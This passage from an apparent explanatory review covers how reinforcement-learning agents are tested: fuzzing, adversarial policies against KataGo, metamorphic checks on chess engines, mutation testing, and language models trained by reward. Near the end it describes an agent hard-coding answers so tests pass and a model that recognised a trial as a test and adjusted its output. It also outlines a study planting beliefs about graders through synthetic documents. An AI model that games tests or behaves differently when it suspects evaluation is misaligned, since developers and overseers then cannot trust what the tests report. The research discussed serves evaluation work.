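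Indago uses a saliency map of the classifier to decide which setting to change next. This is safer than using saliency to explain an agent, because a result counts as a finding only if the agent fails, so a misleading map only wastes some time.

STARLA, from Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also predicts failures, but it searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising episodes. To simplify the prediction, it groups states that look alike to the agent. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$. STARLA turns each expected return into a whole number:

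$$k_a(s) = \lceil Q(s,a)/d \rceil$$

STARLA groups states by dividing the expected return of each action by $d$ and rounding up. Two states belong together if they have the same result for every action, so a larger $d$ makes the groups coarser. With $d = 5$, expected returns of 11 and 14 both become 3, while 16 becomes 4. On two simple control tasks, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing in the same number of episodes.

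Zolfagharian and colleagues also distinguish low reward from unsafe behaviour. A car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more reward, so a search for low rewards could miss its most dangerous behaviour.

Rewards can mislead a search in other ways too. In Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, every successful episode earns the same reward. A fuzzer therefore can't tell a comfortable success from a narrow one. Lin and colleagues instead start from a person's judgement of which situations are hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting and moving fast. Their method tries those first and then spreads its remaining tests evenly over the possible starts. They measured the average number of tests needed to find a first failure, repeating each search 20 times:

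| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest situations first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

In Mountain Car, most failures came from starts some way up the slope. The person's guess, that the hardest start would be at rest in the bottom of the valley, was slightly off. MDPFuzz found the area with most of the failures quickly because rewards were low all around it.

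MDPFuzz needed 2,000 successful episodes for preparation, in addition to its 96 tests. The agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests, so 2,000 random episodes alone would have had a 67% chance of including a failure. For the humanoid robot, the novelty measure took about nine minutes per test, so the researchers had to turn it off.

In three of the environments, Lin and colleagues also compared where agents trained with different algorithms failed. Many failures fell in the same regions, usually the ones a person would expect to be hard. Others were isolated points that nobody would have predicted. The shared regions may reflect the difficulty of the task more than what any particular agent learned. Isolated failures are more useful for learning how one agent differs from another.

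### Comparing the methods

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had 12 hours on each of three tasks, and they repeated every experiment five times. A crash meant that the car in MountainCar did not reach the top within 200 steps, the robot in BipedalWalker fell within 300 steps, or the car in CARLA collided or did not arrive within 200 steps. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings. These are the average numbers of "unique crashes":

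| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated | Alters sensitive inputs and keeps those that lower the reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | Picks starts at random | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | Searches for failures with different kinds of behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates inputs with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
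| CureFuzz | Prefers situations that a second network finds hard to predict | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops an episode early if it resembles earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks, and on MountainCar it was only 2% behind. One reason is its speed: in BipedalWalker, it ran about 445,000 episodes, compared with 7,400 for SeqDivFuzz, which spent much of its time on calculations. The ranking changes for crashes per episode, where QDFuzz had the highest rate at 5.6%, followed by MDPFuzz at 3.3%, random testing at 1.8% and SeqDivFuzz at 1.3%. QDFuzz might therefore be the better choice when only a few episodes can be run, as with a real robot.

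Simulating traffic in CARLA is slow, so every method ran only about 2,000 episodes, and speed mattered less there while good guidance mattered more. Random testing still beat two of the five specialised methods. MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing, but the size of this lead is very uncertain because its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of the average.

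Some of the low numbers reflect how the methods manage their pools of starting inputs. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz drop inputs so readily that they ran out of them within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. In every BipedalWalker run, CureFuzz received 1,000 starting inputs and found almost exactly 1,000 crashes, so it may have stopped using each input after one crash.

Of these methods, only random testing estimates how often an agent fails, and only for the range of starts the tester chose. Fuzzing searches for failures, so its results are not failure rates. QDFuzz's 5.6%, for example, does not mean that the robot falls in 5.6% of walks.

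### How many faults are 11,945 crashes?

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path that follows differs. They defend this with the example of a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the distance and once because it reacted too slowly. But the rule also separates crashes with the same cause, and in a simulator that uses decimal numbers, almost any two starting states differ. In MountainCar, the fuzzers changed only the car's starting position, so many of the 5,861 crashes may differ only by a tiny shift along the slope.

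To estimate the variety of crashes, the researchers grouped those in which the agent behaved similarly. MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes in BipedalWalker fell into an average of 13 groups, fewer than random testing's 15.8. The difference was greater in CARLA, where MDPFuzz found the most crashes but they formed only two groups, while random testing's 157 formed 6.2 and G-Model's 188 formed 10.4. Two may be an overestimate, because the standard measure the researchers used to choose the number of groups cannot be computed for a single group.

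The groups can show how an agent fails. The researchers examined four falls from two of the groups in BipedalWalker. In one group, the robot lost its support while moving slowly and fell forwards. In the other, it leaned back, failed to recover and fell backwards. These descriptions are much more useful than a count of crashes, but they don't identify the fault in the network. Several faults could make the robot fall backwards, and one fault could make it fall both ways.

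Retraining can also indicate whether crashes have a common cause. Kang and colleagues trained the BipedalWalker agent further on the crashes from each method, then ran all the methods again. After training on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. The training therefore reduced the kind of failure that QDFuzz finds but made others more common. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, yet after training on them, every method found between 2% and 80% fewer. This suggests that a small number of varied failures can be more useful for retraining than thousands of similar ones, although the experiment covered only one agent.

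### Why a failure is not an explanation

A failing input disproves the claim that an agent never fails in such a situation, provided that success was possible, but it doesn't show why the agent failed. For example, a fuzzer could find the launch angles that make the Breakout agent described earlier keep hitting the ball straight up the middle. It could not tell whether the agent was acting out of habit, misjudged the bounce or had rarely encountered a vertical ball in training. To distinguish these explanations, someone has to think of other situations in which they would lead to different behaviour.

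Pang and colleagues looked for common causes of failure inside the networks by comparing their activity in crashing and normal episodes. They found clear differences in all five models and concluded that MDPFuzz had triggered abnormal internal logic. A simpler explanation is that the inputs were different. A car heading for a fence has the fence in its camera view, so its network should respond differently even if nothing inside it is abnormal. A better test would compare crashes with episodes in which the car approached a similar fence and stopped in time.

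Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a crash from 25 steps of play. The classifiers were 93% to 100% accurate, even when the training and test crashes were found by different methods. They may be useful as an alarm, but their accuracy is weak evidence that the crashes share a cause. They were trained to distinguish the last 25 steps before a fall from random stretches of successful walks, so they may only have learned to recognise a robot that is losing its balance.

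A rule that covers many failures is more useful for understanding behaviour than a single failure. STARLA's developers extract such rules from the faulty episodes it finds, to describe the conditions under which an agent fails. Each rule is a hypothesis, like those people form from saliency maps, but it is already based on many failures. A tester can check it by changing only the condition in the rule and seeing whether the failure disappears.

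A fuzzer could also search for situations that test claims about behaviour, rather than for crashes. In Breakout, it could look for reachable boards with a nearly finished tunnel that the agent takes longest to complete. If the agent completed the tunnel quickly on even the worst boards, that would be much stronger evidence that it aims for tunnels than a few favourable examples. Nobody appears to have tried this.

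### Searching with a trained opponent

In a two-player game, testers can train a second agent to search for failures in the first. They freeze the agent under test and use reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. This opponent, called an adversarial policy, specialises in that one agent's weaknesses. Testers do not have to edit the game state. Every position arises from legal moves by both agents, which answers the objection that a position could never occur in play.

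The best-known example is in Go, where players place stones on a grid and capture connected groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines a trained network with a search through possible continuations, as MuZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. In its method, called the cyclic attack, the opponent surrounds a ring of stones that KataGo has built, and KataGo does not detect this until it is too late to save them.

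According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), these adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, yet human amateurs easily beat them. Since KataGo beats those same amateurs, giving each player a single strength rating cannot account for all three results.

The attack worked even when KataGo had more time to search and made ten million "visits" per move, each visit being one step of its search through possible continuations. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman Go programs.

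"Superhuman" fairly describes KataGo's results against people who play in the usual way. The cyclic attack disproves the broader claim, easily read into the word, that the program understands any position at least as well as a strong human player does. A high win rate could not have established that claim, because ordinary opponents rarely create the positions in which KataGo goes wrong.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not fix the weakness. Even after a further round of such training in February 2024, the researchers could adapt an older adversary to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo. The new attack used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The original attack won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the training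 seems to have made the attack harder. But KataGo had improved only against particular kinds of ring.

Training an opponent takes a lot of computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that takes less because it needs no training. It searches for game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses and keeps a varied collection of them, much as QDFuzz does with failures. But the agent might never get into some of these situations by itself.

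It is plausible that rings cause KataGo's mistakes, but this explanation began as a pattern that people noticed in lost games. The researchers then compared KataGo's internal activity for groups that form rings and groups that don't. A tester could also intervene by taking a position in which KataGo wrongly rates its ring as safe and moving a few stones so that the group is just as doomed but no longer forms a ring. As a control, the tester would move the same number of stones elsewhere and leave the ring closed. If the ring is the cause, KataGo should rate the group as doomed in the first position and still rate it as safe in the second.

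## How can the tests themselves be trusted?

Automatic testing can turn up crashes that no agent could have avoided. If a driving simulator starts an episode with the car two metres from a wall and travelling at full speed, the car will hit the wall whatever the agent does. Testers therefore have to check whether each failure they find is the agent's fault. They also have to check whether their tests would detect a faulty agent, because one can pass if the tests are too easy.

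### Was the failure avoidable?

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, define a fault by comparing the agent with the best possible one. Let $P(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and let $P^*(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is at fault in $s$ if

$$P(\pi, s) > P^*(s)$$

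For the car facing the wall, both probabilities are 1, so the agent is not at fault. An agent that crashes 30% of the time where the best policy would crash 10% of the time is at fault, even though some of its crashes were unavoidable.

The difficulty is finding $P^*$, because that means working out the best way to act. This is the oracle problem again, and it can distort results badly. When Eniser and colleagues used a search to check the states from which their Lunar Lander agent failed, at least half of the failures turned out to be unavoidable. (Their fuzzer reaches new states partly by taking random actions, which can easily put a spacecraft beyond rescue.)

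### Trying a second agent

One way to check that a failed test was passable is to let another agent attempt it. In their comparison of fuzzers, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, separately trained agent succeeded where the first had failed. In random tests, the agents under test failed 1.1% of the time in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA, while the second agents failed only in CARLA, 2.5% of the time.

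If the second agent succeeds, the task was possible, but if it fails too, the task may be impossible or both agents may have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues drop all cases where both agents fail, so their crash counts probably leave out some real faults. The 2.5% is an average over random starts, but fuzzers concentrate on difficult ones, where the second agent probably fails more often. Lin and colleagues found that agents trained with different algorithms often fail in the same regions, and this check is least useful there.

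Training a strong second agent can take as long as training the first. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, reuse the records of earlier tests instead. Their tool first fuzzes the agent to look for crashes and saves every state, action and reward. It then trains a "challenger" from these records alone, with no further practice in the environment. Finally, it runs both agents from many starting states and reports a problem whenever

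$$R_{\text{challenger}} > R_{\text{agent}} + \delta$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $\delta$ is a margin that the tester chooses. On five control tasks, the tool found an average of 2,518 such cases per task, 50.2% more than the methods it was up against.

The approach assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, so a higher reward from the same start proves that the agent could have done better. But $\delta$ was 0 in all the experiments, so a reward of 1,001 against 1,000 counts as a problem. A long list of cases also doesn't show that the challenger is the better agent, because two equally good agents with different habits would each beat the other from many starts.

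He and colleagues also argue that if the challenger never wins, the agent is close to optimal. This is too optimistic, because the challenger learned only from the agent's own play and may have missed the same opportunities. The method also scores both agents with the reward function, so it can't detect a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, as the one in Kangaroo did.

### Comparing two runs of the same agent

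Metamorphic testing needs only a rule about how a change to the input should affect the output, so it doesn't require a second agent. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If the program's answer for $n$ is $r$, its answer for $n+1$ should be $r \cdot (n+1)$. A tester can check this without knowing the factorial of any number.

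*Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, points out that such rules are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A factorial program that always returns 0 obeys the rule, and a Breakout agent that never moves would pass a test that mirrors the screen.

Rules about single actions have another weakness, which is that a state may have several good actions. A driver who changes lanes in one situation and brakes in a similar one may be right both times. Eniser and colleagues therefore compare outcomes. Their rule is that an agent that solves a task should also solve an easier version of it. If $t$ is an easier version of $s$, the best policy fails from $t$ no more often than from $s$. So if the agent does worse on the easier version, then

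$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \geq P^*(s) \geq P^*(t)$$

and the agent is at fault in $t$. Suppose an agent crashes in 10% of runs on a busy road and in 30% after the tester removes one car. Some policy, namely the agent's own, crashes only 10% of the time on the busier road. The best policy for the emptier road must therefore crash at most 10% of the time, which makes at least 20 of the 30 percentage points avoidable. The tester never has to work out $P^*$.

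Eniser and colleagues tried this on three tasks, which they made easier by removing cars from a two-lane highway, lowering the ground beneath a lunar lander and smoothing the terrain for a walking robot. They also made harder versions to see whether the agent would solve them after failing the original test. The changes have to be small, because an agent that fails one version is unlikely to solve a much harder one.

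The highway task was simple enough for the researchers to compute whether the agent was at fault in each test state. It was at fault in an average of 588.7 states, and the rule identified 553.2 of them, or 94%.

The proof assumes that the tester knows the agent's exact failure probabilities, but Eniser and colleagues estimated them from 50 runs per state and compared each test state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time from every one of these states, and no policy could do better. It would fail about 5 of the 50 runs from the test state, and at least one of the 500 harder states would almost certainly produce fewer failures by luck. Following the rule, the tester would then fault an agent that was playing perfectly. The researchers leave better statistics to future work.

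They also used a version that fixes the random events, so one run per state is enough. This version can flag a good decision as a fault, since a lane change can cause a crash in one particular stream of traffic and still be the best choice on average. This was rarely a problem in Lunar Lander, where comparing failure rates over 50 runs confirmed 98% of the faults found with fixed events.

The rule also depends on the tester correctly judging which version is easier. Removing a car is safe, because the driving that worked before will still work. Smoothing the ground is less certain to make the task easier, because a robot may need a different gait, although a suitable one presumably exists. HackAtari's simplified games rely on the same judgement. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows how a program can work out by itself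 which states are easier in planning problems with formally written rules. Its method found faults much faster than methods that search for a better solution.

### Two evaluations of the same chess position

Metamorphic rules are especially useful when an agent plays better than any available judge. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program trained by reinforcement learning, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can reliably say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct, but even a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela with four rules:

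- If the player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating.
- If the board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting it should not change the rating.
- Swapping the two players' positions, including whose turn it is, should not change the rating for the player to move.
- Making the move that Leela recommends should hardly change the rating.

They used 200,000 computer-generated positions for the rotations and reflections, and 400,000 positions from a database of real games for each of the other rules. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's two ratings differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 0.5 is half the gap between a draw and a win.

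| Change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Make the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Make the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Serious contradictions were rare, but they still occurred in 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to 0% after the move was made. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

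The highest rates came from artificial positions with no pawns, which rarely occur in master-level games. In real positions, swapping the players almost never made a large difference. Letting Leela search eight times as long reduced failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that bred positions to make the ratings differ found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

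A contradiction shows that at least one rating is wrong, but not which one or whether the error matters. Whether errors mattered became the main issue in tests of Stockfish, another superhuman chess program. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues reported many violations of similar rules in Stockfish. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues later repeated the tests and investigated the cause in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*.

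Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, it gave White an advantage of 66. When the researchers swapped the players, Black should have had the same advantage, but Stockfish gave Black 217. The test allows some disagreement. Two scores $x$ and $y$, both from the point of view of the same side, pass if at least one of these conditions holds:

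$$\frac{|x - y|}{|x| + |y|} \leq 0.25 \qquad \text{or} \qquad |x - y| \leq 25$$

Here the difference is 151 and the ratio is 151/283, or about 0.53, so the position fails on both measures. Those scores came from a search 20 half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn. The same position passes at depths of 19 and 21.

Martin and colleagues first reproduced the original results, which used a search depth of only 10. Swapping the players led to violations in 31% of positions with the strictest limits and 10% with the loosest. Searching to a depth of 20 did not reduce violations on the same positions, many of which were random or came from chess puzzles. But on 21,000 positions from online games, also searched to a depth of 20, reflecting the board from left to right caused violations in an average of 3.4% of positions across the different limits. There were almost no violations when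 the limit was above 0.3 pawns.

The researchers traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The program saves time by skipping branches that look worse than what it has already examined. Transforming the board changes the order, so Stockfish skips different branches. When the researchers forced the order to match, 95% of the differences between random positions and their swapped versions disappeared at depth 10, along with 64% of those in positions from online games. At depth 20, matching the order completely removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in positions from online games. Most of the rest were negligible or occurred where one side was already winning easily.

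Martin and colleagues call this behaviour a feature, not a bug, because making the order consistent would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is reasonable if the requirement is to win games. But Stockfish does violate the requirement that equivalent positions get equal scores, which matters to anyone who relies on the score at a fixed depth. The explanation may not apply to Leela, which searches differently.

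### Would the tests notice a faulty agent?

Tests can miss faults as well as raise false alarms. Mutation testing shows how many faults a set of tests misses by adding faults on purpose. In an ordinary program, an engineer might change a plus sign to a minus sign. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if their verdict on it differs from their verdict on the original. If they kill 40 of 50 mutants, the mutation score is 80%.

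Planted faults are informative only if they resemble real ones. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) identifies 48 types of fault in reinforcement learning projects from 2,787 posts on GitHub and Stack Exchange, where programmers discuss their mistakes. It uses these to define 15 mutation operators, each a recipe for planting one kind of fault, and implements eight of them in a tool. The eight include changing the discount factor, cutting training short, delaying the start of learning and changing how much the agent explores.

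An operator alters the settings of the training program, so every mutant needs its own training run. Chance alone could make a mutant worse than the original, or better. The tool therefore treats detection as a statistical question:

1. Train ten normal agents with different random seeds.
2. Train ten mutants with the same seeds, so that each one has a normal counterpart that met the same starting states in training.
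3. Run both members of each pair on the tests and count their failures.
4. Count the mutant as killed if Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a probability below 5% that chance would produce so large a difference.
5. Discard pairs in which the normal agent failed more often, and calculate the share of the remaining mutants that the tests killed.

Suppose the normal agent fails 2 of 50 tests. If the mutant fails 8, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance is about 9%, so the mutant survives. If it fails 10, the probability is about 3%, and the tests kill it. Discarding pairs can make the tests look better than they are. If the tests kill three of ten mutants, the rate is 30%, but discarding four of the other seven pairs raises it to 50%.

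Thomas and colleagues also exclude mutants that would make the score meaningless. Some behave like normal agents even on the starting states used in training, so there may be nothing to detect. Others fail in more than 90% of the training situations that the normal agent handles, so almost any test would expose them.

To see whether the score can distinguish good tests from bad ones, the researchers built a set of each. For the weak tests, they generated 200 random starts and kept the 50 in which the normal agent stayed furthest from failure. For the strong tests, they trained a network to predict where each type of mutant fails and used it to pick 100 difficult starts. These are the average mutation scores:

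| Task and training algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid robot, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid robot, TQC | 5% | 10% |

SAC and TQC are algorithms for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. An earlier tool, RLMutation, gave weak and strong tests nearly identical scores in three of the four cases where a comparison was possible, and scored the weak tests higher in the fourth.

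In Lunar Lander, the weak tests alone missed more than nine in ten of the faulty PPO agents. The humanoid robot results are more worrying, because even the strong tests missed most of the mutants. The Cart Pole scores are close together partly because the normal DQN agent was already weak, so easy tests exposed its mutants.

Some of the gap between the columns may come from the number of tests, since 100 tests can reveal a smaller difference than 50. The strong tests were also tailored to each type of mutant, so their scores measure the method of making tests, and a single fixed set might not do as well.

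### Planting a false strategy

The mutants in these experiments are mostly agents that learned badly. Tests that detect poor training may still miss an agent that scores well by using a shortcut. A test of a behavioural claim should therefore be checked with a different planted fault, an agent that plays well but is known to lack the claimed strategy. Déletang and colleagues had such an agent in their T-shaped maze. It followed the floor, and their intervention exposed this, which is good evidence that the test works.

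A test also needs to be tried on an agent that ought to pass. Knott and colleagues' hand-designed planner served as that agent for the Overcooked tests, but the Breakout tunnel test had no equivalent. Someone could train an agent with an extra reward for completing tunnels in any column, confirm that it does so in ordinary play, and then run it on the same boards. If it also failed, the test would be too strict, and the two PPO agents' failure would be much weaker evidence.

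### Does coverage help?

Mutation testing is expensive because of all the retraining. Coverage is a cheaper way to judge a set of tests. For ordinary programs, it usually means the share of the code's lines that the tests run. Since a line that never runs can't reveal a bug, low coverage is a warning. Researchers adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test}}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

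*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo and colleagues, 2020) studied DQN agents on the Mountain Car task and found that neuron coverage was a poor guide to how well an agent performed. This is unsurprising, because an agent that acts almost at random can visit many kinds of state and activate most of its network while earning little reward. The analogy with code coverage is also loose, since a single neuron may contribute a little to many decisions.

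Measures based on the agent's states have not clearly done better. SeqDivFuzz, which relies mainly on covering new states, found the fewest crashes in two of Kang and colleagues' three tasks. Varied tests also don't guarantee varied behaviour. In BipedalWalker, the starting states of SeqDivFuzz's crashes fell into eight groups on average, but the robot's movements fell into only two. QDFuzz's crashes had two groups of starting states and 16.4 groups of movements. It therefore makes more sense to count the kinds of failure a set of tests has exposed by what the agent did than by where it started.

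### Tests for more than one agent

Most search methods look for states in which one particular agent fails. Another agent might handle those states easily, so developers who train many agents have to repeat the search each time. Betten and colleagues proposed keeping tests that are hard for agents in general. They run each candidate test on a set of $m$ different policies and calculate

$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if every policy fails} \\ \dfrac{\text{number of policies that fail}}{m} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

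With five policies, a test that four of them fail has a difficulty of 0.8. A test that all five fail scores 0, because it may be impossible. If the developers add a stronger sixth policy that passes this test, the test's difficulty rises from 0 to 5/6. Finding the best tests can therefore depend on having one unusually capable policy in the set. A larger set is more likely to include one, but each candidate test then takes longer to check.

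To keep the tests varied, the method summarises the policies' behaviour in each test as two numbers, divides the possible values into a grid, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell. In experiments on four environments, these tests exposed more weaknesses than tests chosen with a single policy.

A reusable set of tests is a good first check, and developers could rerun it after further training as a regression test. It is less suited to finding behaviour peculiar to one agent. If only one policy in five has learned a shortcut, a test that exposes it scores 0.2, and a harder test may replace it in the grid.

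### Testing the training program

Researchers can also plant faults in the training program to measure how well its tests work. *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning* (Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2023) uses property-based testing, in which a programmer states something that should be true for every input and a tool searches random inputs for a counterexample. For example, when Q-learning, the algorithm on which DQN is based, updates its estimate of an action's return, the new estimate should lie between the old one and the target. For 75% of the agents in the study, the tests detected 90% of the planted faults. Such tests are quick because they check individual calculations and don't need a fully trained agent.

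Some bugs show up only in the finished agent. *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software Based on Lyapunov Stability Control Theory*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, uses an idea from control engineering that a system is stable if some quantity, similar to energy, keeps falling until the system settles where it should. The oracle checks whether trained agents behave this way and flags the training program as possibly faulty if they don't. In the paper's experiments, it classified programs as faulty or correct more accurately than people did. It suits tasks such as balancing a pole, where the system has a state to settle in. In Breakout the ball never comes to rest, so a tester would first have to find some other quantity that a good player steadily reduces.

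## What do such tests show about language models trained by reinforcement?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, producing a base model, and many then train it further by reinforcement learning. In the terms used for Breakout, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer or piece of work. A grader, usually a program, supplies the reward, for instance by checking the answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. If the model can use tools, some of the text it writes is commands, and their results become part of the state.

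Text makes some parts of testing easier, because anyone can read the state, edit one sentence and let the model continue, without having to work out which memory cell holds the paddle's position. But a model can respond to a request in so many ways that a person or another program often has to interpret the response. The model may also take an odd sentence in a prompt as a sign of a test and respond differently for that reason, whereas a Breakout agent can't infer from a moved brick why somebody moved it.

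### Interventions on agents that can read

Cherep, Singh and Maes argue for behavioural tests mainly with language-model agents in mind, because these agents have the broadest and least clearly specified tasks. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug and both fixes pass all the tests, but one agent has hard-coded the right answers for the failing cases while the other has repaired the algorithm. An engineer might notice this by reading a few records of the agents' work, but Cherep and colleagues consider such spot checks unsystematic and prone to confirmation bias. They prefer to change one feature of a realistic environment at a time and record what the agent does differently. In earlier work they built software that sits between an agent and a shopping website and changes details on the pages, such as a product's price or rating. The agents were far more sensitive than people to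 every feature the researchers varied.

Cherep and colleagues argue that such tests are needed even when the reward is well designed, because a reward can encourage good behaviour without revealing how the agent produces it or whether it will continue in other conditions. Their debugging example supports this, because rewarding an agent when its code passes the tests seems sensible, but the agent can pass them by hard-coding the answers.

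The objection that the model may notice the intervention is harder to answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was told that its grader preferred one coding style and its user another. In its written reasoning, the model identified the conflict as a test, and it then submitted code in the user's style. A tester who looked only at the code would have concluded that the model puts users first. A changed price on a shopping page is much less conspicuous, so the objection is stronger against some interventions than others.

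### The "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero had learned to correct itself. Partway through a maths solution, the model would write something like "Wait... let's re-evaluate" and start again with a different approach. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented the behaviour as emerging from reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so self-correction was not directly rewarded.

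This claim has two parts, that reinforcement produced the behaviour and that the behaviour leads to better answers. The base model is the obvious control for the first part. Liu and colleagues examined DeepSeek's base model later in 2025 and found that it wrote such passages before any reinforcement. Reinforcement therefore did not create them, though it may have made them more frequent or more useful.

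D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide evidence on the second part in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three fairly small models with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Every 50 training steps, they gave each model the same maths problems. They also tested the smallest model this way on cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car. They sampled eight answers to each question at each of four levels of randomness. They then used another language model, GPT-4o, to label whether each answer contained a change of strategy, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges.

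Changes of strategy appeared in 6.31% of all answers and did not become more frequent with training. These are the results for the smallest model, which produced 723,200 of the answers:

| Task | Answers with a change of strategy | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

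Across all the tasks, 2.57% of answers with a change were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without, but this comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model hardly ever solved either way. In maths, answers with a change were wrong more often, by 18 percentage points overall and by 8 when comparing answers to the same problem. In crosswords, answers with a change were correct more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

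Even the 8-point difference does not show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when its attempt is already failing. But the results are evidence against the idea that changing strategy reliably leads to the right answer, at least in these models.

The researchers tested the effect of reconsidering directly by having the model answer each question again with an added line telling it to reconsider. Accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. In crosswords, accuracy rose by less than half a point. So prompting a model to reconsider can help with maths, even though its own changes of strategy were associated with worse results. A second attempt with a neutral line in place of the instruction would be a useful control, since some of the gain might come from trying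 again.

These experiments provide little evidence about R1-Zero. The smallest model's maths score rose only from 31% to 35% during training, and a skill might emerge only in a larger model that learns much more. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a later relative of R1-Zero, but the paper reports its rate of strategy changes as no more than 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

A more direct test of self-correction would be to plant a mistake halfway through a correct solution and let the model continue. The control would be the same solution without the mistake. If reinforcement teaches self-correction, the trained model should recover from planted mistakes more often than its base model, and by more than its general improvement in maths would explain.

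### Does reinforcement teach models to seek reward?

In CoinRun, nobody could tell whether agents were going for the coin or the end of the level until somebody moved the coin. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, see the same ambiguity in language models. A model may be doing what its developers want or what it expects its grader to reward, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information that the model acts on as if it were true.

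To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
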